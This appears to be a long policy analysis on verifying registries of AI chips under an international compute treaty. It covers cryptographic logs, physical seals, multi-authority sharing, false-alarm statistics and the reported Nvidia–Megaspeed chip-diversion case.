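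An operator's simplest lie is to report that a working chip has failed. The verifier can easily disprove this once the chip is out of its server. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to operate, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not in use. Servers that stay powered on in their racks are harder to judge, and there may be many of them. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports on a cluster of 2,880 chips over 160 days, in which 3.83 percent of the eight-chip servers were faulty at any given time, and more than 7 percent on the worst days. For the invented operator, 3.83 percent would be about 96 servers containing 766 chips. If chips fail independently, as *InfiniteHBD* assumes, only about 100 of those chips would be broken. The rest would be healthy chips in servers awaiting repair, more than twice the 322 chips that could reach the draft treaty's prohibited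 limit in 90 days.

A high number of idle chips is weak evidence of cheating, though. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of newly introduced hardware, reports that availability rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last. It also reports that repair times depended mainly on when the outside servicing company could do the work. If a repair seems to be taking too long, the verifier should therefore ask that company before accusing the operator.

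### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash has a fixed length, typically 32 bytes, however long the text behind it. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. An operator can use these properties to link its log entries in a chain:

h₁ = HASH(entry 1)

h₂ = HASH(entry 2 and h₁)

h₃ = HASH(entry 3 and h₂)

Each value depends on every entry before it. If the verifier holds h₂₀₀₀₀ and somebody later edits entry 50, every value from h₅₀ onward changes, and the last no longer matches the verifier's copy. But a chain is an inefficient way to prove that one entry is in the log. To check entry 1, the verifier would need all 19,999 later entries, or at least their hashes, which total 640 kilobytes.

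A Merkle tree needs much less. The operator hashes each of the 20,000 entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 10,000 values. It repeats the pairing and hashing, carrying any odd value up unchanged, until a single value, the root, remains after 15 rounds. The root commits the operator to the whole list, because changing any entry would change the root.

To prove that 004417's entry is in the list, the operator sends the entry and the value it was paired with in each round, which is at most 15 values, or 480 bytes. The verifier hashes the entry, combines the result with the first value, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining value. If the final result equals the root, the entry is in the list. The first value is the hash of a neighboring entry, and someone could identify that entry by guessing serial numbers and racks until the hash matched. To prevent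 this, the operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the number only when it reveals the entry.

Such a proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one about a chip. The operator could prove that chip 004417 was in rack 87 and leave out the later entry recording its move. The verifier therefore needs to read the whole log, if necessary in a room at the operator's site, or have the operator commit separately to the current list each day.

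### A precedent on the web

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority, but an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may give an impostor a certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. This version is experimental, but it builds on experience from deploying an earlier one.

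The logs only ever grow, and anyone can check that they have. Suppose a log has four entries on Monday, with root k, and three more on Tuesday. Tuesday's tree has two branches, k for the old entries and l for the new ones:

Tuesday's root = HASH(k and l)

The log's keeper sends l. A reader who kept k from Monday combines the two and compares the result with Tuesday's root. If someone had edited one of the first four entries, Tuesday's tree would contain a different value in place of k, and the check would fail. This check, called a consistency proof, needs a few more values when the old entries don't fill a whole branch (four if Monday's log had three entries). The number stays small, and 16 values are enough for the operator's log of just over 20,000 lines.

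A consistency proof shows the order of the entries but not their dates, so an operator could write a year of entries in one night without being detected. To prevent this, the operator can send each day's root to an outside party, who signs and dates it to prove that the entries existed by then. To prove that the entries weren't written long before, the verifier can send a new random number every morning for the operator to include in the day's first entry. The day's later entries must then have been written between the number's arrival and the outside signature.

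A dishonest operator could also maintain two logs, each consistent with its own past, and show them to different readers. Suppose the log shown to inspectors at Site A lists 1,000 chips there, while the log shown to inspectors at Site B lists the same chips at Site B. Neither team would find a fault in its own copy, but if they compare roots over the phone, the roots will differ. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator lied. If one copy is newer, the teams can demand a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator won't be able to produce. Laurie and colleagues call this comparison "gossip" and leave its design to further research, but it is easier for a few inspectors to manage than for millions of browsers.

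A chip registry would lack some of the conditions that make the web's Certificate Transparency logs useful. The authority that issues a web certificate usually doesn't keep the log, and the specification has websites present evidence from several logs in case an authority and a log operator conspire. With a chip registry, the chip operator would both write the entries and keep the log. Website owners also have a strong reason to look for false certificates in their own names. No outsider has a comparable interest in an individual chip, so the verifier would have to check the entries itself.

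### False from the start

A log can prove that nobody has altered an entry since the operator committed to it, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If the operator lists chip 004417 as failed while the chip is training a model in a storeroom, the log will preserve the false entry. Certificate Transparency has the same limit, and Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not themselves detect false certificates.

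The log makes lying riskier because the operator has to choose its lie before it knows what the verifier will ask. If the operator logs a false chip failure on 3 March, the entry has to agree with that day's power readings, the manufacturer's repair records and whatever an inspector sees in April. If it conflicts with any of them, the verifier has a signed and dated false statement from the operator.

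The operator has less opportunity to falsify data that a device commits to as it measures. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) proposes an electricity meter that builds its Merkle tree inside a protected part of its processor, so that later changes to the readings are detectable. A power meter on each server could work the same way. It would protect the readings, but not statements made by people, such as a technician's report that a chip is beyond repair.

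### Committing before the sample

An operator that wants to keep its list in the building during an inspection can give the verifier only the root and the number of entries. If the verifier then draws entry 7,316, the operator must reveal that entry with its proof. It can't substitute a better entry, because an entry's position determines how its hash combines with the others on the way to the root. The proofs for a sample of 296 entries total about 142 kilobytes.

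The commitment has to come first, or the operator could correct only the chosen entries. The operator could also evade detection if the numbers that select the sample came from a formula it can calculate. Suppose the two sides save a message by deriving the sample from the root. With 200 false entries, a sample of 296 misses all of them 5 percent of the time. The operator could change one of the random numbers in its entries, recompute the root and see which entries the new sample contained. On average it would need 20 attempts to find a sample with no false entries, which would take a computer seconds. The verifier must therefore use fresh random numbers and withhold them until it has received the commitment.

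Cankaya's network taps follow the same order. Cankaya argues that this order favors the verifier because a government that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once.

### Seals, cameras and enclosures

If someone swaps two chips without recording it, the log will still pass every test. The verifier therefore needs a way to detect that someone has accessed the hardware.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
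|---|---|---|
| Seal on a door, bag or cabinet | Somebody has opened it since the last check | Who did it, when, and what they did inside |
| Camera | People and equipment moving, with times | Anything out of view or inside a server |
| Access log | Whose badge opened which door | What the person carried, and who was really using the badge |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | An attempt to reach the board | Everything until somebody inspects it |
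| Tamper-responsive enclosure | A breach at the moment it happens | Changes outside the enclosure |
| Supervised transfer | Substitution or diversion on the way | Whatever happened before the inspector arrived |

These measures work best when inspectors check them against each other. Suppose a camera shows someone at rack 112 at 2 a.m., the access log records a name, and the registry lists no repair for that night. To hide the visit, the operator would have to alter the footage and the access log, or invent a repair. If the operator also commits to its footage and access logs every day, it would have to do this before anyone has asked about the visit.

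An enclosure can protect a single chip or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne describe a tamper-responsive type with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Piercing the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the device then erases its keys or disables the chip. In another version, the key is generated from the mesh's electrical properties, so breaking the mesh destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

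None of these measures is secure against every attacker. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War. They found four devices on sale with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. They think governments could probably compromise even the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal for the chip limits at issue here, because opening 322 enclosures undetected is much harder than opening one. Cankaya adds that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the equipment. He therefore proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data center and which devices they touch, and checking a random sample of the seals.

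Repairs create a more ordinary problem, because an enclosure protects best if nobody opens it. At the assumed replacement rate of 2 percent a year, a sealed eight-chip server has about a 15 percent chance of needing a new chip within a year, and a sealed rack of 40 chips has about a 55 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside, so that the group can keep working after a few fail. That would be expensive, but operators need spares anyway. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projected from two and a half years of failures on a university system that large installations would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their work requires. An operator might therefore need 1,000 to 4,000 extra chips to keep 20,000 working. Ordinary seals are well suited to spares in a storeroom. The operator could keep a month's supply unsealed and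 leave the verifier's seal on the rest.

### Moving and destroying chips

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would add human supervision to these physical measures. It would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The inspectorate would have to approve each transfer, could send someone to watch, and could demand records of who held the chips along the way. In a safety or security emergency, notice could be given as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the inspectorate had certified their destruction. Nobody could destroy a chip without supervision or salvage its parts without permission.

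The inspector should record the identity of each broken chip before it is destroyed, so that the operator can't pass off working chips as scrap. The operator should keep the chip's entry in the log permanently. If a chip listed as destroyed later uses its device key to answer a challenge, then a different chip was destroyed in its place.

The notice period is harder to reconcile with repairs. The draft's definitions don't cover "transfer", but it presumably means moves between facilities, since every replacement would take two weeks if it included moving a spare from the storeroom to a rack. Even under that reading, a failed chip would have to wait 14 days before going to the manufacturer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on training with faulty hardware, assumes that recovery from a hardware failure takes three to five days in total, and says this may be an underestimate.

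If the operator keeps spares in stock, the delay need not stop any work, but supposedly broken chips will pile up. At about one failure a day, 14 chips would be waiting. The pile could be much larger, because *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If the 5 percent rate applied to individual chips and every failed chip had to be sent away for repair, about 467 would be waiting at any time. The verifier would want the pile kept under seal. It could also shorten the wait by approving a shipment every second Monday in advance and accepting the list of serial numbers the day before.

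### How long a false entry can last

A verifier can ask for a new copy of the registry at fixed intervals, a report of each event, or continuous evidence from the chips. The table assumes that 1,000 registered chips have moved to an unmonitored location, and gives the longest time before the verifier receives anything that could reveal the move. Together, the chips perform 3.5 × 10²² operations a day at the 40 percent utilization used earlier.

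| Evidence | Longest delay | Work the 1,000 chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| New register every 90 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations |
| New register every week | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Each event reported within a day | 2 days | 6.9 × 10²² |
| Challenge to every chip each day | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²² |
| Challenge to every chip each hour | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The draft treaty's 90-day interval is therefore too long to enforce its own prohibited limit. Event reports take two days rather than one because, as Laurie and colleagues explain, a log that has a day to add an entry and may also show readers a day-old root can hide the entry for two days.

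These are the shortest times in which the verifier could notice a change, and they assume the evidence is accurate. An operator that leaves an event out will probably leave it out of the next register too, and the false entry will last until an inspector finds it. If there are four inspections a year and each has an even chance of finding a set of 200 false entries, there is a one-in-four chance that the first two will both miss them. Daily challenges don't depend on the operator's honesty in the same way, but they reach only chips that have entries. Under a sensible regime, the operator would log events as they happen and commit to the log every day, while the verifier would challenge the chips that can answer and send inspectors at random.

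Operators may object that they replace hardware too often to log every change. The best recent figures come from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during training on about 32,000 chips. At that rate, the invented operator's 2,500 servers would have about six interruptions a day. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in the paper, but an interruption does not always mean a replacement, and rebooting the server fixed many of the kernel faults. Between a third and a half of the interruptions came from categories that include faults in the AI chip itself, which suggests that this operator would replace at most two or three chips a day. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. That rate is nearly three times as high per chip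 and would mean 16 failures a day for this operator.

At IBM's upper figure, again assuming that it applies to individual chips, the operator would have 1,000 failures a month, or 33 a day, 30 times the rate assumed so far. Even if each led to a replacement with seven log entries, the log would grow by only about 230 lines a day, which a computer could easily process. The second signatures would take one storekeeper about eight hours a day, assuming 15 minutes spent on each replacement, which is a small expense for a company whose chips cost some $600 million.

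The objection is stronger when applied to mistakes. With 12,000 replacements a year and an error in one of every hundred, the verifier would face 120 discrepancies a year, any of which might be a deception. Cankaya proposes testing a monitoring system before deployment to learn what its false alarms usually look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The verifier could also check the direction of the errors. A careless technician should list dead chips as working about as often as they list working chips as dead, so carelessness would be a poor explanation if nearly all 120 errors removed working chips from monitoring.

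## When several authorities depend on the same registry

So far a single verifier has done all the checking, but a large operator would probably answer to several. Suppose the invented operator's Site A is in one country and Site B in another. Both host governments want to know what computing is on their territory, the country that exported the chips wants to know that the chips are still there, and a treaty inspectorate wants to know about large training runs. These four authorities could each demand a separate list or all rely on one.

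A shared list saves the operator work. At the assumed rate of 400 replacements a year, with seven log entries each, the operator writes 2,800 entries about replacements alone. Reporting them separately to four authorities would mean writing 11,200. Different formats also produce discrepancies between honest reports. If one authority counts packages and another counts dies, an operator with 8,000 B200s will correctly report 8,000 to the first and 16,000 to the second.

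A shared registry also makes it easier to catch two companies claiming the same chip. Suppose the operator and a company abroad pass 1,000 chips back and forth, so that each has them when its own authority's inspectors visit. Neither authority can discover this from its own list. If both lists go into one registry with a device key in every entry, either both companies list the chips' real keys and 1,000 keys appear twice, or one of them lists other keys and the borrowed chips fail the inspectors' challenge. If each company leaves some chips for the other to register, those chips appear on neither list, and the authorities would still need the manufacturer's production list to find them.

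Authorities that share a registry are likely to stop collecting their own data. If they do, an operator that gets one false entry into the registry deceives all four.

### Three checks of one list

Suppose three authorities each check the registry, and each check catches 90 percent of false entries. If the checks are independent, the share of false entries that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

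If three authorities each catch 90 percent of false entries and their misses are independent, about one of 1,000 false entries would survive all three checks. But if all three checks start from the same false list, they may miss the same entries, and up to 100 would survive. This could happen if the operator listed 100 working chips as failed and none of the authorities tested chips listed as failed. The second and third checks would then catch no false entries that the first had missed.

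Real checks usually fall in between. Suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that all three share. That cause hides 1 percent of false entries from every authority, and separate misses that coincide by chance add a little under 0.1 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, eleven times as many as with full independence. A fourth check with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 1.0 percent. The authorities would gain much more by finding and removing the shared cause.

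However many authorities there are, they will all miss unlisted chips if they draw their samples from the registry.

### Testing for independence

An authority can look for reasons two checks might fail together by asking who produced the data, who chose the sample, who pays the checker and who can alter the result before the authority receives it. If the two checks share any answer, one mistake or one dishonest person may defeat both. In the Supermicro-linked case, prosecutors say that the people under audit arranged for a friendly auditor and sent him photographs of the servers, so they would have influenced the answers to at least three of the four questions.

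Evidence can be useful even if the monitored company controls it or pays for it. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and this mostly works because auditors can lose their licenses. But the authority should also look for evidence that the company doesn't control. For example, it can check a log written by the operator's software against a power meter that belongs to the verifier. A second log from the same server would be a poor check because the operator controls that too.

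Cankaya applies similar reasoning to hardware. To avoid relying on a single chain of trust, he would build each network tap from several simple devices with separate supply chains, have each compute the same hash, and compare the results. A saboteur would then have to compromise all the suppliers.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips and checking that newer models are genuine. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented this as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there. According to Tom's Hardware's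 *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, an earlier requirement applied only to Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia has some leverage over these companies because partners get preferred access to scarce chips.

News reports differ on who checks the chips under the new arrangement. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes it as a way for export officials to audit the chips. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes Nvidia itself verifying identities and locations during inspections by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials make their own check if they choose the chips and receive the signed answers directly, but they are relying on Nvidia's judgment if the company just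 tells them that the chips passed.

| Question | Fleet Intelligence report | Nvidia's site visit | Commerce inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the data? | The chips, through software on the cloud company's servers | Nvidia's staff, from what the customer lets them see | Officials, if they do the tests themselves |
| Who chose the sample? | The cloud company, by deciding where to install the software | Nvidia, within the limits that the customer sets | Officials, perhaps from a list that Nvidia or the operator supplied |
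| Who pays the checker? | Nvidia, which also sells the chips | Nvidia | The US government |
| Who can alter the result? | The cloud company before the data leave, and Nvidia afterwards | Nvidia | Commerce |

Nvidia pays for both the software and the visits and could alter the results of either, so they are less independent of each other than they look. Each can still expose lies that the other might miss. A visitor might notice a locked room full of servers that don't run the software, and the software might report that a chip was moved the day after the visit.

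The operator, vendor and regulator should therefore have separate jobs. The operator knows where its chips are and has to declare them, install the software and explain any differences. The vendor can say which chips it made and whether a signature is genuine. The regulator should choose the sample, see the evidence before anyone summarizes it, and decide what it means. A vendor is badly placed to make that last decision, because finding that a customer has diverted chips would lose it sales and might expose its own mistakes. Nvidia is appointing a chief compliance officer, who could improve its compliance but would still work for the seller, reporting to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board.

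TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. An export official would need that data. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is at most roughly 1 percent of the 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the end of 2025.

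A server seller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his company would install the software if promising to do so helped customers get approved. If licensing officials do count such a promise in an application's favor, the export license, Nvidia's approval of the customer and perhaps the host country's records will all depend on the same data.

### What Nvidia counted at Megaspeed

A vendor's count may settle little, as shown by the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that inspectors had already questioned about missing chips. C4ADS has linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore is also investigating. Megaspeed denies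 wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

On 29 October 2026, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. But a count of installed chips leaves out any still in boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment there was still waiting to be installed. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them inspect some of the boxes. Two days before that testimony, Huang had told House committees that he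 did not know why Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

The boxes may have been labeled correctly, since servers often arrive before a building is ready. But a count can rule out diversion only if somebody compares it with the number of chips the customer received. If a company had received 5,000 chips and inspectors counted all 4,000 that were installed and running, they would still know nothing about the other 1,000. Huang told the House committees that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia's files may not contain the full number either. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports Huang's explanation that Nvidia sells to computer makers and sees very little once they sell the finished machines.

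A count also goes out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that in April, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. That is enough to power about 49,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Any chips that had been running there had to stop or move, so an authority would want to know whether the count was made before or after the contract ended.

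The count also does poorly on the independence test. Nvidia's staff did the counting, Megaspeed influenced what they could open, Nvidia had earned money from the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the result. The four questions also don't cover personal ties. Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information, and China calls the spying accusation groundless. Checkers and their supervisors should declare personal ties as well as financial ones.

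None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that Nvidia may have done everything it could and that its tracking could still be consistent with diversion. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* reports that Huang told the senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but attributed this to buyers several sales down the chain. Lawmakers who interviewed both Huang and Teter say that Teter contradicted parts of Huang's account, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’*.

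News from the closed House session shows why the origin of evidence matters. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips were diverted. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks says Huang acknowledged that American chips were diverted but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Such reports all rely on Meeks's description of the same interview, though a reader who saw several of them might mistake them for separate confirmations.

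### Ways to share the registry

The authorities also have to decide how much of the registry each of them needs.

| Method | What an authority gets | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Every entry and every change | Its own searches, samples and comparisons | A leak exposes everything |
| Restricted query | An answer about one chip or site | Checking a chip at a border or before a resale | Whoever answers can lie, and learns what the authority is interested in |
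| Totals only | Number of chips by site or country | Comparing capacity with a quota or with sales | Errors can cancel out |
| Commitment with selective disclosure | A root hash, then the entries or fields it has a right to see | Sampling without a full copy | The operator must keep the data and cooperate |

Giving each authority a full copy of the registry makes the authorities most independent, because no one else decides what they can look for. But the list can then leak from more places. If each authority has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one among four authorities is nearly 8 percent. A competitor could learn when the operator was expanding and for which customers. An enemy planning an attack might learn which buildings mattered most, though it could probably find the largest ones from satellite images.

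Restricted queries let a customs officer check whether a key belongs to a registered chip and in which country, without seeing the customer's name. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one official would need at least 200 days to copy all 20,000 entries. The operator shouldn't run the query service, because if inspectors looked up rack 112 in the morning, the operator could guess where they would go that afternoon.

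Totals reveal the least, and they may be enough for a country that only wants to know whether it is near an import quota. But if two companies claim the same chips, totals can't show which ones. If the operator reports 20,000 chips and the company abroad reports 5,000, both totals look plausible, and only a comparison with sales of 24,000 would show that 1,000 chips had been counted twice.

Commitments let authorities see different parts of the same list. The operator could commit to each of the seven fields in an entry separately, labeling each field with the entry's number so that nobody can combine fields from different chips. For 20,000 entries, this makes 140,000 values, and proving one takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The export authority could then see a chip's country and model while the treaty inspectorate saw its site and monitoring device. Both authorities would hold the same root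 and could compare it without revealing anything else.

To find duplicates, each company could also submit a hash of every chip's public key (the half of the device key that anyone may see). If two companies submitted the same hash, the authorities would ask both about it. Outsiders couldn't guess the keys the way they might guess serial numbers. The manufacturer could still recognize the hashes, because it issued the certificates for the keys. That would worry a government that distrusts the manufacturer's country.

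Rival states would probably accept less sharing than allies. Under Cankaya's proposal, confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form, and the other side learns only what both sides have agreed to disclose. This protects secrets well, but the foreign authority has no data of its own to search for things it didn't think to ask about. More private methods make the authority more dependent on whoever keeps the full list. A reasonable arrangement would give the host government a full copy of the registry, and give foreign authorities the daily root, the key hashes and the right to choose entries for inspection.

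### Most alarms are false

With several authorities checking, disagreements will be common, and most will have innocent causes. Suppose the authorities monitor 200 sites, of which 4 are cheating. A test catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites:

Real alarms = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

False alarms = 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

Share of alarms that are real = 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 27 percent

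Although the test is fairly accurate, nearly three in four alarms are false, because honest sites far outnumber dishonest ones. If only one site were cheating, about 8 percent of alarms would be real. An authority that punished every site the test flagged would mostly punish honest companies.

Each additional authority adds more false alarms if it acts alone. Four authorities that each ran such a test would together flag about 36 honest sites. If they shared their results and acted only on sites that at least two tests flagged, they would act on fewer than 3 honest sites and still catch nearly all the cheats. But this works only if the tests err for different reasons. If all four rely on the same out-of-date entry, they will flag the same honest site, and their agreement will look like proof that the site cheated.

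### Settling a discrepancy

Suppose 24 chips in three servers at Site B, all listed as in service, fail to answer the host government's daily challenge. The procedure should begin with checks that take little effort and become more intrusive only if the company's explanation is inadequate.

1. The authority saves its evidence, including that day's root, and gives the operator a correction window of five working days. The operator shows that two of the servers went for repair and that a clerk forgot to record it. The manufacturer confirms this, and the operator adds a late correction to the log. Eight chips remain.
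2. The authority takes a second measurement by another method. The verifier's power meter shows that the third server is drawing 10 kilowatts, so it is running but not answering.
3. Inspectors take a wider sample, concentrating on servers of the same type and on work by the same technicians. They find two more servers that behave in the same way.
4. An inspector visits without notice, has the operator open the three servers and challenges the chips directly.
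5. The authority makes a written finding of error, deliberate deception or an unresolved case, and gives its reasons.

The length of the correction window should depend on how much computation a cheating operator could do in it. In five days, eight chips can do little, but 1,000 hidden chips could perform 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of the amount the draft treaty prohibits. For a discrepancy that large, the authority should send someone at once or have the operator pause the affected racks.

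The second measurement is valuable if it is independent of the first. In the example of 200 sites, an independent test of the same accuracy on the flagged sites would raise the share of alarms that are real from 27 to 87 percent. Repeating a test that makes the same errors would leave the share near 27 percent. A site that failed the first test and passed an independent second one would still have about a 4 percent chance of cheating, twice the average, so the authority shouldn't dismiss it entirely.

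### Who has to prove what

The operator should have to explain a gap, because it has the repair tickets, the access logs and the hardware. An authority that had to prove what happened to each missing chip would rarely succeed, and operators would soon learn that losing records protects them. The authority should have to prove deception before it punishes anyone. For measures short of punishment, the evidence it needs should depend on how much the measure would hurt an innocent company. An alarm with a 27 percent chance of being real justifies a second measurement and perhaps a short delay in new shipments, but not a fine.

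The Entity List, the American trade blacklist, deliberately uses a much lower standard than a criminal court would. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so suppliers now need licenses to sell to them, which officials will generally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Alibaba said the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was a mistake because Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't fully answer the charge, since the standard also covers what a company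 might do.

Another government could easily mistake such a listing for a finding that diversion took place. A shared registry should therefore record the standard of proof for each adverse decision and whose evidence the decision relied on. The committee that made the listings represents five US departments, but if all five had read the same file from Commerce, their agreement would add little to the evidence in that file.

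### Malfunction or deception

Some discrepancies will remain ambiguous after a visit. Suppose the hash from device M-112 doesn't match the data the operator produces. Cankaya points out that the mismatch doesn't show whether someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cheating becomes less risky if operators can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse under false accusations if the authority treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

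The effect on deterrence can be large. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the chance of detection is 90 percent, the penalty must be about 1.1 times the gain to deter cheating. If the authorities dismiss half of the cheating they detect as malfunction, the chance of punishment falls to 45 percent and the penalty must be about 2.2 times the gain.

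Engineers can rule out some explanations for the mismatches by swapping devices. An inspector could exchange M-112 with M-113, the device on the next rack, without telling the operator in advance. If the mismatches move with M-112, the device is probably faulty. If they stay at rack 112, the cause is in the rack or in the operator's data. That wouldn't prove deception, because a bad cable at the rack would have the same effect. The authority should keep any faulty device and replace it with one from another supplier, since a sabotaged device may look broken.

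Cankaya thinks an agreed procedure should end in a finding of either error or malice, but he hasn't designed one, and he asks experts what the field could learn from inspectors of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Probably no procedure could always reach such a finding, because a skilled cheat would choose a method that resembles an ordinary fault. A more realistic rule would allow an unresolved finding but give it consequences, such as counting the disputed chip-hours as used and inspecting that site more often for a year. An honest operator can tolerate those consequences, while one that relies on faults to hide its work will soon have a long record of them.

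### Passing on a correction

When one authority finds an error, the others may continue to act on the old entry. Suppose the government hosting Site B discovers that 1,000 chips are missing. If it corrects only its own copy, the export authority may approve more shipments to the operator, assuming that all the earlier chips are still there. The registry should therefore record who received each entry and notify all of them within a day of a dispute, a correction or a finding. Each authority should confirm that it received the notice and review any decision that depended on the entry.

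An authority's notice that an entry is wrong can itself be mistaken, and a shared registry would spread the mistake as quickly as a correct finding. Until the operator's correction window has closed, the entry should be marked as disputed, with the old text still visible. The notice should name the authority that found the problem and the method it used. Otherwise, a second authority may copy the correction into its own records, and a third may mistake the two matching records for independent checks.

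Vendors should have to report as well. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until 17 months later. In the meantime, another supplier checking the Entity List would have found no warning about Megaspeed. When Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told Commerce about its decision, Huang said he didn't know the details, IANS reports. A vendor's refusal to sell may rest on a suspicion that proves unfounded, so it shouldn't count as a finding. But if a customer is reluctant to open boxes, an official has reason to inspect them, and that information is most useful in the first few days, before anyone has had time to move the boxes.
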